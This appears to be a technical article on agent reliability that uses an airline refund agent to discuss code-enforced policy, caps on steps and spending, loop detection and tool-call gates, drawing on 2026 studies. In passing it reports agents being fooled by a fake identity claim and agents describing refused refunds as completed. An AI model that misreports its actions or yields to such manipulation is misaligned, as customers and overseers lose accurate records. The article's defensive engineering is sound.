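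Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that builds an engine for such checks. But their central claim follows from the definitions and doesn't depend on test results. *ActPlane* (2026) provides some evidence that such rules are common. It had a coding agent translate 607 written policies into rules that an operating system could enforce. Of these, 28% included a condition about an earlier event, and 214 (35%) needed an "unless" clause for exceptions.

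A check on proposed actions also does nothing when the agent fails to propose a required action. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts omitted requirements, such as a missing confirmation, as a main kind of policy failure. Code can block a refund until the confirmation has arrived. But if the airline must send every customer a written summary after a cancellation, and the agent never proposes sending one, there is no tool call to block. The paper's system tracks where each request stands in a workflow and tells the agent what is still missing. It is simpler to have code send the summary.

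### Salesforce's move to Agent Script

Salesforce, the customer-relations software company, ran into both problems with Agentforce, its platform for building agents. In the earlier version, a model read the instructions and chose every action. A trade blog post, *What the "Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs" crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, reports that one customer, Vivint, found its satisfaction surveys weren't going out despite clear instructions to send them. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui, the Salesforce executive who led the redesign, describes a test of an early refund agent. An engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund.

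The company announced Agent Script in October 2025, a language in which a builder can mix lines that run as code with text for the model to read. The code can fix the order of steps, choose between branches with if/else conditions, and store results in variables so the model doesn't have to remember them.

Salesforce illustrates this for software architects with a bank transfer. The script checks that the customer has given both accounts and a positive amount, that the amount is within the limit, and that the balance covers it. The model doesn't receive the transfer tool until all the checks pass, and the tool then takes the account numbers and the amount from the script's variables. The model still interprets what the customer wants, asks for missing details, explains why a transfer failed and presents the alternatives.

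Mui chooses between code and prompt by asking how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate. Verifying a customer's identity should involve none, because whether she has proved it is a question with a right answer, while how to ask warmly for an order number can be left almost entirely to the model.

Salesforce's guide for architects also lists problems besides models' failure to follow instructions. Even a simple exchange took at least three model calls, agents lost track of which steps a customer had completed, and a process that varied from run to run was hard to defend in a compliance review. Code would help with all three problems even if models followed instructions perfectly.

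Press reports described the change as a loss of trust in language models. Holmes and McLaughlin reported in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* that executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a Salesforce marketing executive: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, disputed that account in an interview for Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* He said that models remain central, but that 90% consistency is not good enough in finance or healthcare.

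Writing a rule in Agent Script doesn't automatically make it binding. The launch post, *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025), shows a weather agent first as a prompt and then as a script. The script passes the city to the forecast tool from a variable, but it keeps "Always include forecast confidence level" as text for the model, so the model can still leave it out.

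Salesforce's documents disagree on what the platform guarantees. In a guide to controlling agents, Salesforce product managers Kharrat and van Leuken present a legal disclaimer as a line the model must output word for word. But the line begins with a vertical bar, which marks text for the model elsewhere in their guide, and Salesforce's guide for architects warns that such lines carry no guarantee. Kharrat and van Leuken also write that code placed after the model's reasoning always runs, but according to the architects' guide, the platform skips that code whenever the model uses a tool whose output goes straight to the customer. Builders should test both cases before relying on either.

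### Tests of prompts with and without code

Salesforce benefits if Agent Script succeeds, and Mui gives no failure rates from before and after the change. No independent test of Agent Script seems to exist yet. The closest evidence comes from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same division of labour with other software. It ran three models on τ²-bench with the policy in the prompt, and then again with a program that also checked each action against the policy.

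| Model | Airline, prompt only | Airline, prompt and code | Retail, prompt only | Retail, prompt and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| All three | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The figures are shares of tasks completed successfully. The program blocked nothing in most airline tasks. In those where it did block an action, average success rose by 31.1 percentage points, because an agent that gets the reason its action failed can often find a permitted way to help. The gain was small in retail, and Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks, by three trials in 200.

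Yu and colleagues used a much smaller model, which broke the rules far more often. Their checks cut the share of data-changing calls that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. The agent completed about as many retail tasks as before and probably more airline tasks. Over half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses missing from the extracted rules.

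### When judgment does better

Kharrat and van Leuken, product managers at Salesforce, warn builders that too much scripting can turn agents into "glorified chatbots", the older programs that followed a fixed tree of questions and failed when a customer said something unexpected. Someone planning a holiday may care first about price, location or dates, so no single order of questions suits everyone.

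This is a good argument against scripting conversations, but a weaker one against limiting a single action. Suppose a customer's father has died, and she asks for $450 back on a non-refundable ticket. Nobody wrote a rule for her case, but the refund ceiling sends her request to a person who can make an exception. She has to wait, whereas a rule that simply refused her would do real harm. The airline can't send every request to its staff, though. Kaptein and colleagues point out that people who get too many approval requests may start approving them without looking, so only rules that prevent expensive mistakes should end in a handover.

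Rules also accumulate. Kharrat and van Leuken imagine an IT help desk that handles 500 kinds of request, where one large script covering them all could break whenever a policy changed. They recommend writing small fixed procedures for the important tasks, such as resetting a password, and letting the model choose among them. The airline can do the same by putting its limits in the refund and cancellation tools and leaving the conversation unscripted.

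Models can translate rules into code cheaply, but this only partly solves the maintenance problem. In *ActPlane*, a coding agent wrote 607 rules for $0.028 each, against an estimated $11 each for an engineer, and all of them compiled. However, a rule that compiles can still be wrong, as the telecom rule was, so most of the work is now checking rules and keeping them up to date.

One way to limit the number of rules in code is to wait for evidence from the agent's logs before adding them. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) proposes starting with an agent and turning its work into fixed procedures once its records show that a method works. Kharrat and van Leuken suggest starting with prompts and moving a workflow into a script where the logs show the agent struggling. Waiting makes sense for the order in which an agent asks its questions, but it is a bad way to decide on an airline's refund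 ceiling, because the logs would reveal the need for one only after the airline had lost money.

The hardest objection to answer is that capable models may handle exceptions better than any rule. In October 2026, when OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, it reasoned that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Palumbo and colleagues' results partly fit this idea. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the three models on the airline tasks, gained most from the code, while Gemini, the strongest, gained nothing. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

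These tests can't show whether a model would make better exceptions than the policy allows, because τ²-bench counts any breach of the policy as a failure, even one a sensible manager would have approved. The instructions also clearly require a person to decide on refunds above $200, so they leave no gap for the model to fill with its own judgment. OpenAI's document likewise allows judgment only within firm boundaries that the company sets.

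The airline can still use the model's judgment without giving it the final decision. The agent can describe the bereaved customer's situation to the member of staff and recommend a refund. If staff approve nearly all the refunds it recommends between $200 and $300 over several months, the airline has good evidence for raising the ceiling to $300, which a programmer can do by changing one number.

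## Setting caps on steps, money and time

The airline can take its refund ceiling from its policy, but there is no policy for how many steps an agent should get to answer a customer. A cap that is too low cuts off agents that were about to finish, while one that is too high makes the airline pay for agents that keep repeating themselves as a customer waits. Most software kits have a setting for such a cap, but they differ in what they count and in what happens when an agent reaches the limit.

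### What three kits count

Anthropic's and OpenAI's kits both cap steps with a setting called `max_turns`. LangChain, an open-source framework that works with many companies' models, has separate limits for model calls and tool calls. OpenAI's default was ten steps in version 0.6.0 of its kit, according to Tessl's copy of the documentation. Anthropic's kit and LangChain have no limit unless the developer sets one.

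| Setting | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, `max_turns` | Steps | The run ends with the result `error_max_turns` |
| Anthropic, `max_budget_usd` | Dollars spent | The run ends with the result `error_max_budget_usd` |
| OpenAI, `max_turns` | Steps | The kit raises the error `MaxTurnsExceeded`, or returns a reply the developer wrote |
| LangChain, model-call limit | Steps, per run or per conversation | The run ends with a standard message, or raises an error |
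| LangChain, tool-call limit | Tool calls, per run or per conversation | By default, the kit refuses further calls and the run goes on |

Anthropic tells developers to set its limit to the number of steps that use tools, plus one for the final text. With that extra step, the customer in the earlier example would have received her reply as well as her refund. A team that writes its own loop can make sure the model replies by sending the last permitted request without tools, so that the model can only write.

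In OpenAI's kit, a developer can register a handler that returns fixed text when the agent reaches the turn limit, instead of raising an error. The documentation's sample text is "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." An airline would need clearer wording, since its customers probably don't know what a turn limit is. The developer can also keep the fixed text out of the conversation history, so that the model doesn't read it as its own earlier reply.

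Once an agent reaches LangChain's tool-call limit, the default setting returns an error message for each further tool request, and the run continues until the model ends it. A limit of 20 tool calls with no limit on model calls therefore leaves the loop without a hard stop. A stricter setting, `end`, stops the run. According to LangChain's guide, this raises an error if the same reply also requested other tools, but according to the LangChain reference, those other calls are skipped with an explanation. Developers should test the setting on their installed version.

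Code that handles the end of a run should also check the type of result before the "stop reason". In Anthropic's results, the stop reason field holds the reason the model's last message ended, even when the run hit its cap. Anthropic notes that the field may then read `end_turn`, the value for a normal finish, so a program that checks only this field could record the run as a success.

### Many tool calls in one step

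A cap of 30 steps limits the model to 30 replies, but each reply can include any number of tool calls. Suppose a customer wants the cheapest flight next month, and the model requests a lookup for each of 30 dates in a single reply. That counts as one step but sends 30 requests to the booking system. If the model did this at every step, a 30-step cap would allow 900 requests.

The airline therefore needs a second counter, for tool calls. The documentation for Synaptic, a small open-source kit, states that a reply with three tool calls raises its tool counter by three. Its example sets limits of 10 model calls and 30 tool calls, and the agent stops when it reaches either one.

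Some tools should have their own limit. Thirty lookups may be harmless, but few customers need more than two refunds. LangChain's limit can apply to one named tool across a whole conversation, but the program then has to store the count with the conversation, as it does with the count of failed attempts.

A program should count each call before it starts. Anthropic's kit can run several read-only calls at the same time, and if the program counts calls only as they finish, ten simultaneous lookups could all pass the check when the agent has only one call left.

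### Money and time

The number of steps is a fair guide to what a run costs. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) repriced 600 published runs of coding agents. Step counts explained 84% of the variance in cost on a logarithmic scale, while the average size of the tool results explained 4%.

Later steps cost more than earlier ones, though, because the harness sends the whole conversation again each time. Suppose the first request is 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments by which providers charge) and every step adds 500. Over *T* steps, the model reads this many tokens:

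5,000 × *T* + 500 × *T*(*T* − 1)/2

That comes to 367,500 tokens for 30 steps and 1,185,000 for 60, so doubling the steps more than triples the tokens processed. Providers give a large discount on text they have recently processed, and Kumar and Pandey use 90% in their calculations. The discount makes the rise in cost less steep but doesn't remove it.

A cap on money limits spending directly, and Anthropic calls a budget a good default for agents in production. Anthropic's budget also covers subagents, which an agent can start to do part of its work. Spending adds up across the whole conversation, while the step count restarts with each new message.

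A run can still exceed its budget, because the kit can count a reply's cost only after receiving it, so the reply that reaches the limit still completes. If a run has spent $0.97 of a $1.00 budget and the next reply costs $0.08, the total is $1.05, plus whatever any subagents spend before the kit stops them. A company that must never spend more than $1.00 on a run has to set the limit lower.

Knowing how much costs vary helps in choosing a budget. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) made 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five coding tasks, with different task descriptions and reasoning settings. The costs of repeated runs with the same setup typically differed by a factor of about 1.3. Smékal could predict a new task's costs from one trial run and the cost pattern of the other four tasks, with a typical error of 36%. Multiplying the prediction by 1.9 was enough to cover the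 average cost in 90% of setups.

Individual runs can vary much more than averages do. Smékal cites earlier work in which identical runs differed by up to a factor of 30. A money cap of two or three times the expected cost would allow most ordinary runs to finish and still stop one that costs 30 times as much.

An agent's run needs an overall deadline and a timeout on each model call and tool call. The harness can check the deadline before each step, but that check can't interrupt a call to a booking system that has stopped responding, because the harness is waiting for the result. OpenAI's kit has a timeout for tools, which developers can set to raise an error. Timeouts don't replace the deadline, because 30 steps with one tool call each, at up to 60 seconds per call, could take half an hour.

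Here is the earlier loop with all four caps. The numbers are illustrative.

```
while true:
    if steps == 30 or spent >= 2.00 or now() - start > 180:
        return stop_with(saved_work)
    reply = call_model(conversation, timeout = 30)
    steps = steps + 1
    spent = spent + cost(reply)
    if reply.tool_calls is empty:
        return reply.text
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if tool_calls == 60: return stop_with(saved_work)
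        tool_calls = tool_calls + 1
        result = run_tool(call, timeout = 10)
        save(call, result)
        append(conversation, call, result)
```

These counters cover one turn. The cap on the number of turns is set separately. Only testing can show whether any of these caps works on every path through a real program.

### Saving work before the cap

The line `save(call, result)` matters as much as the caps. In one experiment in *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), nine runs of a coding agent reached a 90-minute limit, and the researchers scored them on what they had committed, meaning saved to the project's version history. On later inspection, seven were on course for a correct solution, but only two had committed one, so the other five counted as failures.

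A developer on OpenAI's forum describes the same problem in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*. The agent reached its limit while calling tools, and although it had done some of the work, the developer could retrieve neither a final answer nor the last tool result. Catching the error and retrying once produced the same error. OpenAI's kit does attach details of the run to the error, in a field that Tessl's copy of the documentation lists as `run_data`. Anthropic's error results include a session number that a program can use to resume the run and restore everything the agent had read and done.

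It is safer for the harness to record each result as it arrives. If the airline's agent reaches its cap after cancelling a flight but before refunding it, the record shows a cancelled booking and no refund. Code can then put both facts in the message to the customer and in the notes for whoever takes over, without asking the model what happened.

Reaching a cap can be harmless if the work is saved. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) reports that three of 40 runs of an automated research system hit their step limits. One of them still got a perfect score because it had finished the research and was only rechecking it.

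### A cap at the 75th percentile

A simple way to set a step cap is to run the agent without one, see how long its runs are, and choose a cap that cuts off the longest. *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2026) tested this with three models from 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. It set each model's cap at the 75th percentile of its uncapped run lengths, the length that three quarters of those runs stayed within. The caps were roughly 64 steps for Claude 4 Sonnet, 45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66 for GPT 4.1. After every step, the harness also showed the agent how many steps it had left.

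| Model | Solved without a cap | Solved with cap and reminders | Solved with cap alone (estimate) | Cost saved with cap and reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 71% | 63% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 65% | 54% | 68% |
| GPT 4.1 | 62% | 57% | 54% | 38% |

The losses are small next to the savings. Gemini solved two more tasks with the cap than without it, though a difference of two tasks in 100 could easily be chance. Gao and Peng do describe one task on which the capped agent found a correct fix in 35 steps, while the uncapped one misread an error message and spent 82 steps on a wrong solution, repairing faults it had introduced.

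Tighter caps hurt performance much more, especially for some models. With the cap at the 25th percentile, Claude still solved 60% of tasks. Gemini, capped at 19 steps, solved 26% and produced no solution for 63 of the 100 tasks.

Gao and Peng also tried giving agents a lower cap at first and extending it once if they reached it. Claude, for example, started with 52 steps and could get 12 more. This reduced costs by a further 12% to 24% compared with a fixed cap at the 75th percentile, and the share of tasks solved changed by at most two percentage points.

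The paper attributes the saving to the steps a fixed cap wastes on easy tasks. That can't be the whole reason, because an agent that finishes an easy task in 20 steps costs the same under a cap of 52 as under a cap of 64. The agents probably finished sooner because the reminders showed them fewer remaining steps. If so, the extension would save little in a harness that doesn't show the model how many steps remain.

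### The same cap on recorded runs

A second study, *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), found the 75th-percentile cap much more harmful. It applied the cap to recorded runs of an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on tasks from the same benchmark. The cap cut costs by 13% to 21% but lowered the share of tasks solved by 8 to 16 percentage points.

They got these figures without running the model again. Their replay method works like this:

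1. Record every command the agent issues during a full run.
2. Run the same commands again in a fresh copy of the project, without calling the model, and save the agent's patch (its changes to the code) after each one.
3. Score every distinct patch with tests the agent never saw, and add up what the run had cost by that point.
4. For any stopping rule, look up where it would have ended the run, what it would have submitted and how much it would have saved.

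This works because a rule that only ends a run can't affect anything the agent did beforehand. The method also compares each run with a shortened version of itself, which removes most of the luck in comparing separate runs. Yang and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point change in the success rate takes 56 tasks with replay and about 1,200 with new runs, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. They checked the final patches from replay or saved snapshots against the recorded ones. The patches matched in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, although this doesn't prove that every intermediate patch was right.

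For the same reason, replay can't test a rule that changes what the agent reads. Yang and colleagues say this about the one-time extension, which comes with a message to the agent. The same limit applies to the reminders in the basic version, so they tested the cap without its reminders.

Gao and Peng also estimated the effect of a silent cap, one the agent doesn't know about, by going back to their uncapped runs and counting every success that exceeded the cap as a failure. They estimated a loss of 8 to 12 points, close to the 8 to 16 that Yang and colleagues found. Success falls because the cap cuts off a quarter of runs by definition, and many of those would have succeeded.

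With reminders, Gao and Peng's agents left three or four tasks in 100 without a patch, compared with about 25 in the estimate for a silent cap. Reminders plausibly help, since the negotiating agents described earlier reached far more deals when they could see the time remaining. But Gao and Peng also allowed up to three attempts at a task if the agent produced no patch, so an agent that ran out of steps may have had another try. Their estimate for the silent cap allows no second try, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reminders.

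It isn't clear how often such retries happened. Under the tightest cap, Gemini ended with no patch on 63 tasks. Three full 19-step attempts at each of those tasks would have taken 3,591 steps, but the paper reports a total of 1,749 steps for all 100 tasks. Either the agents rarely got a retry after hitting the cap, or the totals leave out the retries and the true savings are smaller.

A builder who copies the 75th-percentile cap should therefore copy the reminders too, and submit whatever the agent has when it reaches the cap. In Yang and colleagues' replay, submitting the current patch at the cap reduced the loss from 8–16 points to at most 4.3. They calculated these figures before correcting an error in how they scored some patches, so the figures may be inexact.

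In customer service, a reminder such as "two steps left" might lead an agent to skip a question it ought to ask, such as whether the customer wants a voucher or a refund. Coding benchmarks wouldn't reveal this problem. But the agent can't skip the identity check or the refund ceiling if code enforces them.

### Stopping when the work is done

A cap does not depend on whether the agent has already finished. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B often kept running commands after the work was done. In the simpler of the two harnesses they tested, it ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, and these commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of those runs, it then submitted the patch it already had.

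Their alternative is to end the run once the agent's tests have passed twice on the same patch. In 386 new runs, this cut costs by 22.8% and lowered the solve rate by 1.0 percentage point. They had decided in advance to count the rule as safe only if the data ruled out a loss of more than two points. The data did not rule that out, so the rule failed. It had passed before they corrected the scoring, when the estimated loss was zero.

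The results also depended on the harness and the model. In the second harness, the same model more often used its extra steps to fix real mistakes, and the rule saved 54% but lowered the score by 2.8 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they fixed, so stopping early improved its results slightly. Some models rarely ran the project's tests, so the rule seldom took effect.

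Asking the model to stop worked badly. An instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4%. When Yang and colleagues asked the agent after its first passing test whether it wanted to submit, it said yes in 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In most of the cases where it chose to carry on, its patch was already correct. A counter in code did better here than the model's own judgment, even though the counter relied on the agent's tests and about 30% of the patches that passed those tests failed the hidden ones.

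The airline has better evidence that a task is finished than a coding agent gets from its own tests. If a customer asks for a cancellation and a refund, code can check the booking record and, once both have gone through, request one last reply without tools. This would stop the agent too early if the customer had also asked about her return flight, so the rule suits simple requests better than long ones.

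### Runs that needed more steps

Smékal's study first capped runs at 60 steps, and 112 runs hit the cap. Smékal reran them with a cap of 120 steps, and 108 completed successfully.

The result shows that the model could do the tasks, so an operator would have been wrong to take those 112 runs as evidence of what it couldn't do. It doesn't show that nearly all the original runs would have finished if left alone, because the 108 successes came from fresh attempts. Some of them may have taken fewer than 60 steps, since the typical run on any of the five tasks took fewer than 40.

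The original cap also stopped runs with sparse task descriptions more often, because the agent needed extra steps to work out what was wrong. An airline's support agent could have the same problem with a customer who writes "my flight is messed up" and gives no booking number. A cap based on the average conversation would cut off vague or complicated requests most often, so the airline may want a higher cap for group bookings, for example, than for single tickets.

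*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) varied the step and token limits for two models on 30 problems. One model, nemotron-3-ultra, missed 71 answers over 18 rounds of testing, and in 59 of those cases a limit had stopped the run. Recording only right and wrong answers would have made the model look much less accurate than it was.

The other mistake is to trust a single round. With 50 steps, the same model solved 21 of the 30 problems in the first round and 27 in each of two repeats, although switching to a different computer cluster between rounds may have contributed to the difference. Someone comparing the first round with a single round at another limit would probably have credited the new limit with an improvement that was mostly chance.

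### Repeated calls and lack of progress

An agent that keeps sending the same failing request can waste its whole allowance of steps. Code can catch this earlier by comparing each tool call with recent ones. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes such a check on a coding task. When the agent repeated the arguments of a call it had made seven steps before, without having changed any source code in between, the harness added a message telling it to stop repeating itself and change its approach.

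The second condition prevents many false alarms, such as flagging an agent for rerunning a test after it has edited the code. For the airline, a repeated lookup would be wasteful if neither the booking nor the customer's request had changed since the last one. Even then, some repeats are legitimate, such as checking whether a pending refund has cleared, so the detector should exempt tools whose results can change on their own.

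Exact matching misses a loop if the agent happens to vary its calls. The agent with the supplier invoices changed its parameters slightly each time, so no two calls were identical. The harness can catch this by also counting each tool's failures, whatever the arguments, or counting the steps since anything last changed in the booking system.

Both kinds of detector would have missed, for much of its run, the uncapped agent that worked on a wrong solution for 82 steps. It kept rewriting the same piece of code, so its calls differed and the files kept changing. Detecting a change in code is much easier than judging whether the change is an improvement, so a builder needs a plain cap as a backup to the detectors.

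When the detector fires, the harness can send the model an instruction, as in *Same Model, Different Harness*, but the model may ignore it. A reasonable arrangement is to send one such message and end the run if the detector fires again. This gives the agent a chance to recover from a bad guess and limits how long it can repeat itself.

### Choosing the airline's cap

Gao and Peng's percentile would be a poor choice for the airline. It would cut off 250 of every 1,000 conversations, and staff would have to help each of those customers. An unfinished task in a benchmark is just another failure, but here it costs the airline money, which the airline can weigh against the cost of letting the agent continue.

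Suppose the airline has allowed 1,000 runs up to 50 steps each. A step costs $0.05, and handing a customer to a person costs $6. Sixty runs are unfinished at step 30, and 6 of them succeed by step 50. These figures are illustrative.

Letting those 60 runs continue for 20 more steps costs up to 60 × 20 × $0.05 = $60. It saves six handovers, worth $36. The other 54 customers need a person in either case, so their handovers cancel out. On these figures, the cap belongs at 30. The same sum works for any proposed increase: it pays when

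*s* × *H* > *n* × *k* × *c*

Here *n* is the number of unfinished runs, *k* the number of extra steps, *c* the cost of a step, *s* the number of extra successes and *H* the cost of a handover. Working through several possible caps shows where the gain runs out:

| Change in cap | Unfinished runs | Extra successes | Cost of extra steps, at most | Handovers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 to 30 | 150 | 90 | $75 | $540 |
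| From 30 to 40 | 60 | 4 | $30 | $24 |
| From 30 to 50 | 60 | 6 | $60 | $36 |

The $60 is slightly too high, because the runs that succeed don't use all 20 steps. But if the other 54 do, they alone cost $54, which is still more than $36. Later steps also cost more than the average one, so the $60 may instead be too low. It also leaves out the customers' time. At ten seconds a step, those 54 people would wait more than three extra minutes before reaching someone who can help.

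The answer depends largely on how many of the unfinished runs would succeed. At the rate in Smékal's reruns, about 58 of the 60 would finish. That would save $348 for the same $60, so the airline should raise the cap to at least 50. A cap copied from another company's agent may therefore be badly wrong, even if both agents use the same model.

Six successes in 60 are also too few for the airline to rule out that raising the cap to 50 would pay for itself. The increase would break even at ten successes in 60, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2 to 12 in 60. With 10,000 runs and the same proportions, the airline could rule it out.

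To collect those runs, the airline has to let some conversations go past step 30. Once the cap is in place, the logs end there, so the airline can't tell from them how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded. It could give a small random share of conversations a cap of 50, with the refund ceiling and the identity check still in force, and redo the calculation whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

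## Checking actions before they run, and stopping a run

A cap limits how long an agent can run, but not what it does in that time. The airline's agent could pay a stranger $900 in its second step, well inside any sensible cap. To prevent that, the harness has to check each tool call before running it.

### A gate for refunds and identity

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments the model supplied and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". The gate calls no model and changes no data, so the same inputs always give the same answer. If it rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and the model receives a structured reason instead of the tool's result.

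The airline's gate also needs to know who has logged in:

```
function check(call, session, db):
    if call.tool not in {lookup, cancel, refund}:
        return reject("UNKNOWN_TOOL")
    customer = session.verified_customer      # set by the login system
    if customer is none:
        return reject("NOT_VERIFIED", next = "ask the customer to log in")
    booking = db.find(call.args.booking_id)
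    if booking is none or booking.owner != customer:
        return reject("NOT_FOUND", next = "ask for the booking number again")
    money_out = amount_paid_by(call, booking) # 0 for a lookup
    if money_out < 0:
        return reject("BAD_AMOUNT")
    if money_out > 0 and booking.refunded + money_out > 200:
        return reject("NEEDS_PERSON", refunded = booking.refunded,
                      limit = 200, next = "request staff approval")
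    return allow
```

Suppose a verified customer has already received a $120 refund on her booking, and the agent proposes another $90. The total would be $210, above the $200 ceiling, so the gate rejects the call. The rejection message gives the model the amount already refunded, the ceiling, and the fact that staff can approve more. A bare "error" would omit the reason, and the model might start trying smaller amounts.

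Several lines close loopholes. The function `amount_paid_by` also counts any fare that a cancellation returns automatically. The gate rejects negative amounts because a refund of −$300 would lower the recorded total and make room for a $500 one. A missing booking and somebody else's booking produce the same answer, so that a stranger can't find out which booking numbers exist.

If a reply contains two refunds of $150 and the harness checks both before paying either, the function alone can't stop both from passing. The harness has to lock the booking while it checks, pays and records each refund.

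The reason for a refusal also has to reach the model before it writes to the customer. Otherwise an airline's agent, for example, may tell a customer that a refused refund went through. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, first tested a gate that reported each refusal only at the next turn. With a small model, Qwen3.6-35B, the agent described 70 of 86 refused actions as completed. After they moved the notice to the same turn, it described none of 89 that way.

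### Four gates in airline tests

Gates are most useful where the tools accept any well-formed request. In the airline part of τ²-bench, the cancellation tool checks that a booking exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids the cancellation. Reddy and colleagues ran a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on these tasks and found that 78% of its failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error.

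Four gates written from the airline's policy blocked cancellations that the fare rules didn't allow, changes to the number of passengers, baggage updates that broke the allowance, and changes to any record the agent hadn't read first.

| Model | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
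| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The small model also became more consistent. It solved 4 of the 50 tasks in all five attempts without gates, and 13 with them. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the GPT-5.2 test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 0.4 to 20.8 points. But GPT-5.2 also improved on these tasks with the rules that Palumbo and colleagues wrote, which makes a real effect more likely.

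The gates behind this average differed widely. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked change. They also removed gates one at a time from a set that included a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocked correctly | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
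| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate. It was especially effective in a task where the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agents handled that task correctly in 16 of 16 attempts with the gate and in at most 1 of 16 without it, because the gate used the booking record instead of the user's claims.

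Only 5% of the baggage gate's blocks were correct: it stopped two bad updates and 40 legitimate ones. The passenger-count gate made no wrong blocks, yet success went up when Reddy and colleagues removed it. Differences of a few points may be chance, but a correct refusal doesn't always help an agent finish the task. An operator should review a sample of each gate's refusals separately, because the overall success rate could rise even while one gate keeps blocking legitimate requests.

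Gates added little where the tools already checked their own rules. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, a forbidden cancellation returns an error and changes nothing. Success on these tasks went from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them. The difference could be due to chance, and much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected retries. This suggests that an airline that controls its own booking system could more simply put the $200 comparison inside the refund tool, where it would apply to every program that pays refunds.

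### Blocking or informing

A rejection also gives the model information, so some of these gains might have been possible without blocking any actions, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test a more forceful prompt or a rejection without a reason, and they wrote the gates with the evaluation tasks in view.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects more directly. They built a gate from the same airline policy and tested it with a larger open model, Qwen3-235B. With the gate, the model's success rate rose from 39% to 54%. Showing the model the state without enforcing anything raised the rate to 52%. The gate made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted forbidden changes.

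If the aim is to complete more tasks, good information may therefore help almost as much as a gate. But the gate blocked every change that broke one of its rules, which better information can't guarantee. A wrong change to the data still occurred in 35% of the gated conversations, down from 54%, because an agent can cancel the wrong flight without breaking a rule.

### When a blocked agent tries again

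In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the same check kept blocking the agent's actions, and the agent failed all five attempts at the task. The harness needs to end the run after a set number of refusals.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give each rule a severity level that determines the response:

- **Tolerate:** the harness logs a warning and runs the call.
- **Block and warn:** the harness refuses the call and tells the model why. If the model's very next call is identical, the harness treats it as deliberate and runs it.
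- **Soft block:** the harness refuses the call and lets the model try again, but ends the run after a set number of blocked attempts.
- **Hard stop:** the harness ends the run at the first violation.

Block and warn suits rules with many legitimate exceptions. It would be useless for the refund ceiling, since an agent could pay $450 by repeating the request.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial procedures, with tools that did simple arithmetic. They set the soft block to end the run after three violations of the same rule, and scored each run by the weighted share of the procedure's rules that it followed.

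| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Soft block scored below the "block and warn" setting for six of the seven models. It was the worst of the three settings for three of them, although the paper's text says four. Elkoussy and Perez attribute its lower scores to runs that ended before the model could recover.

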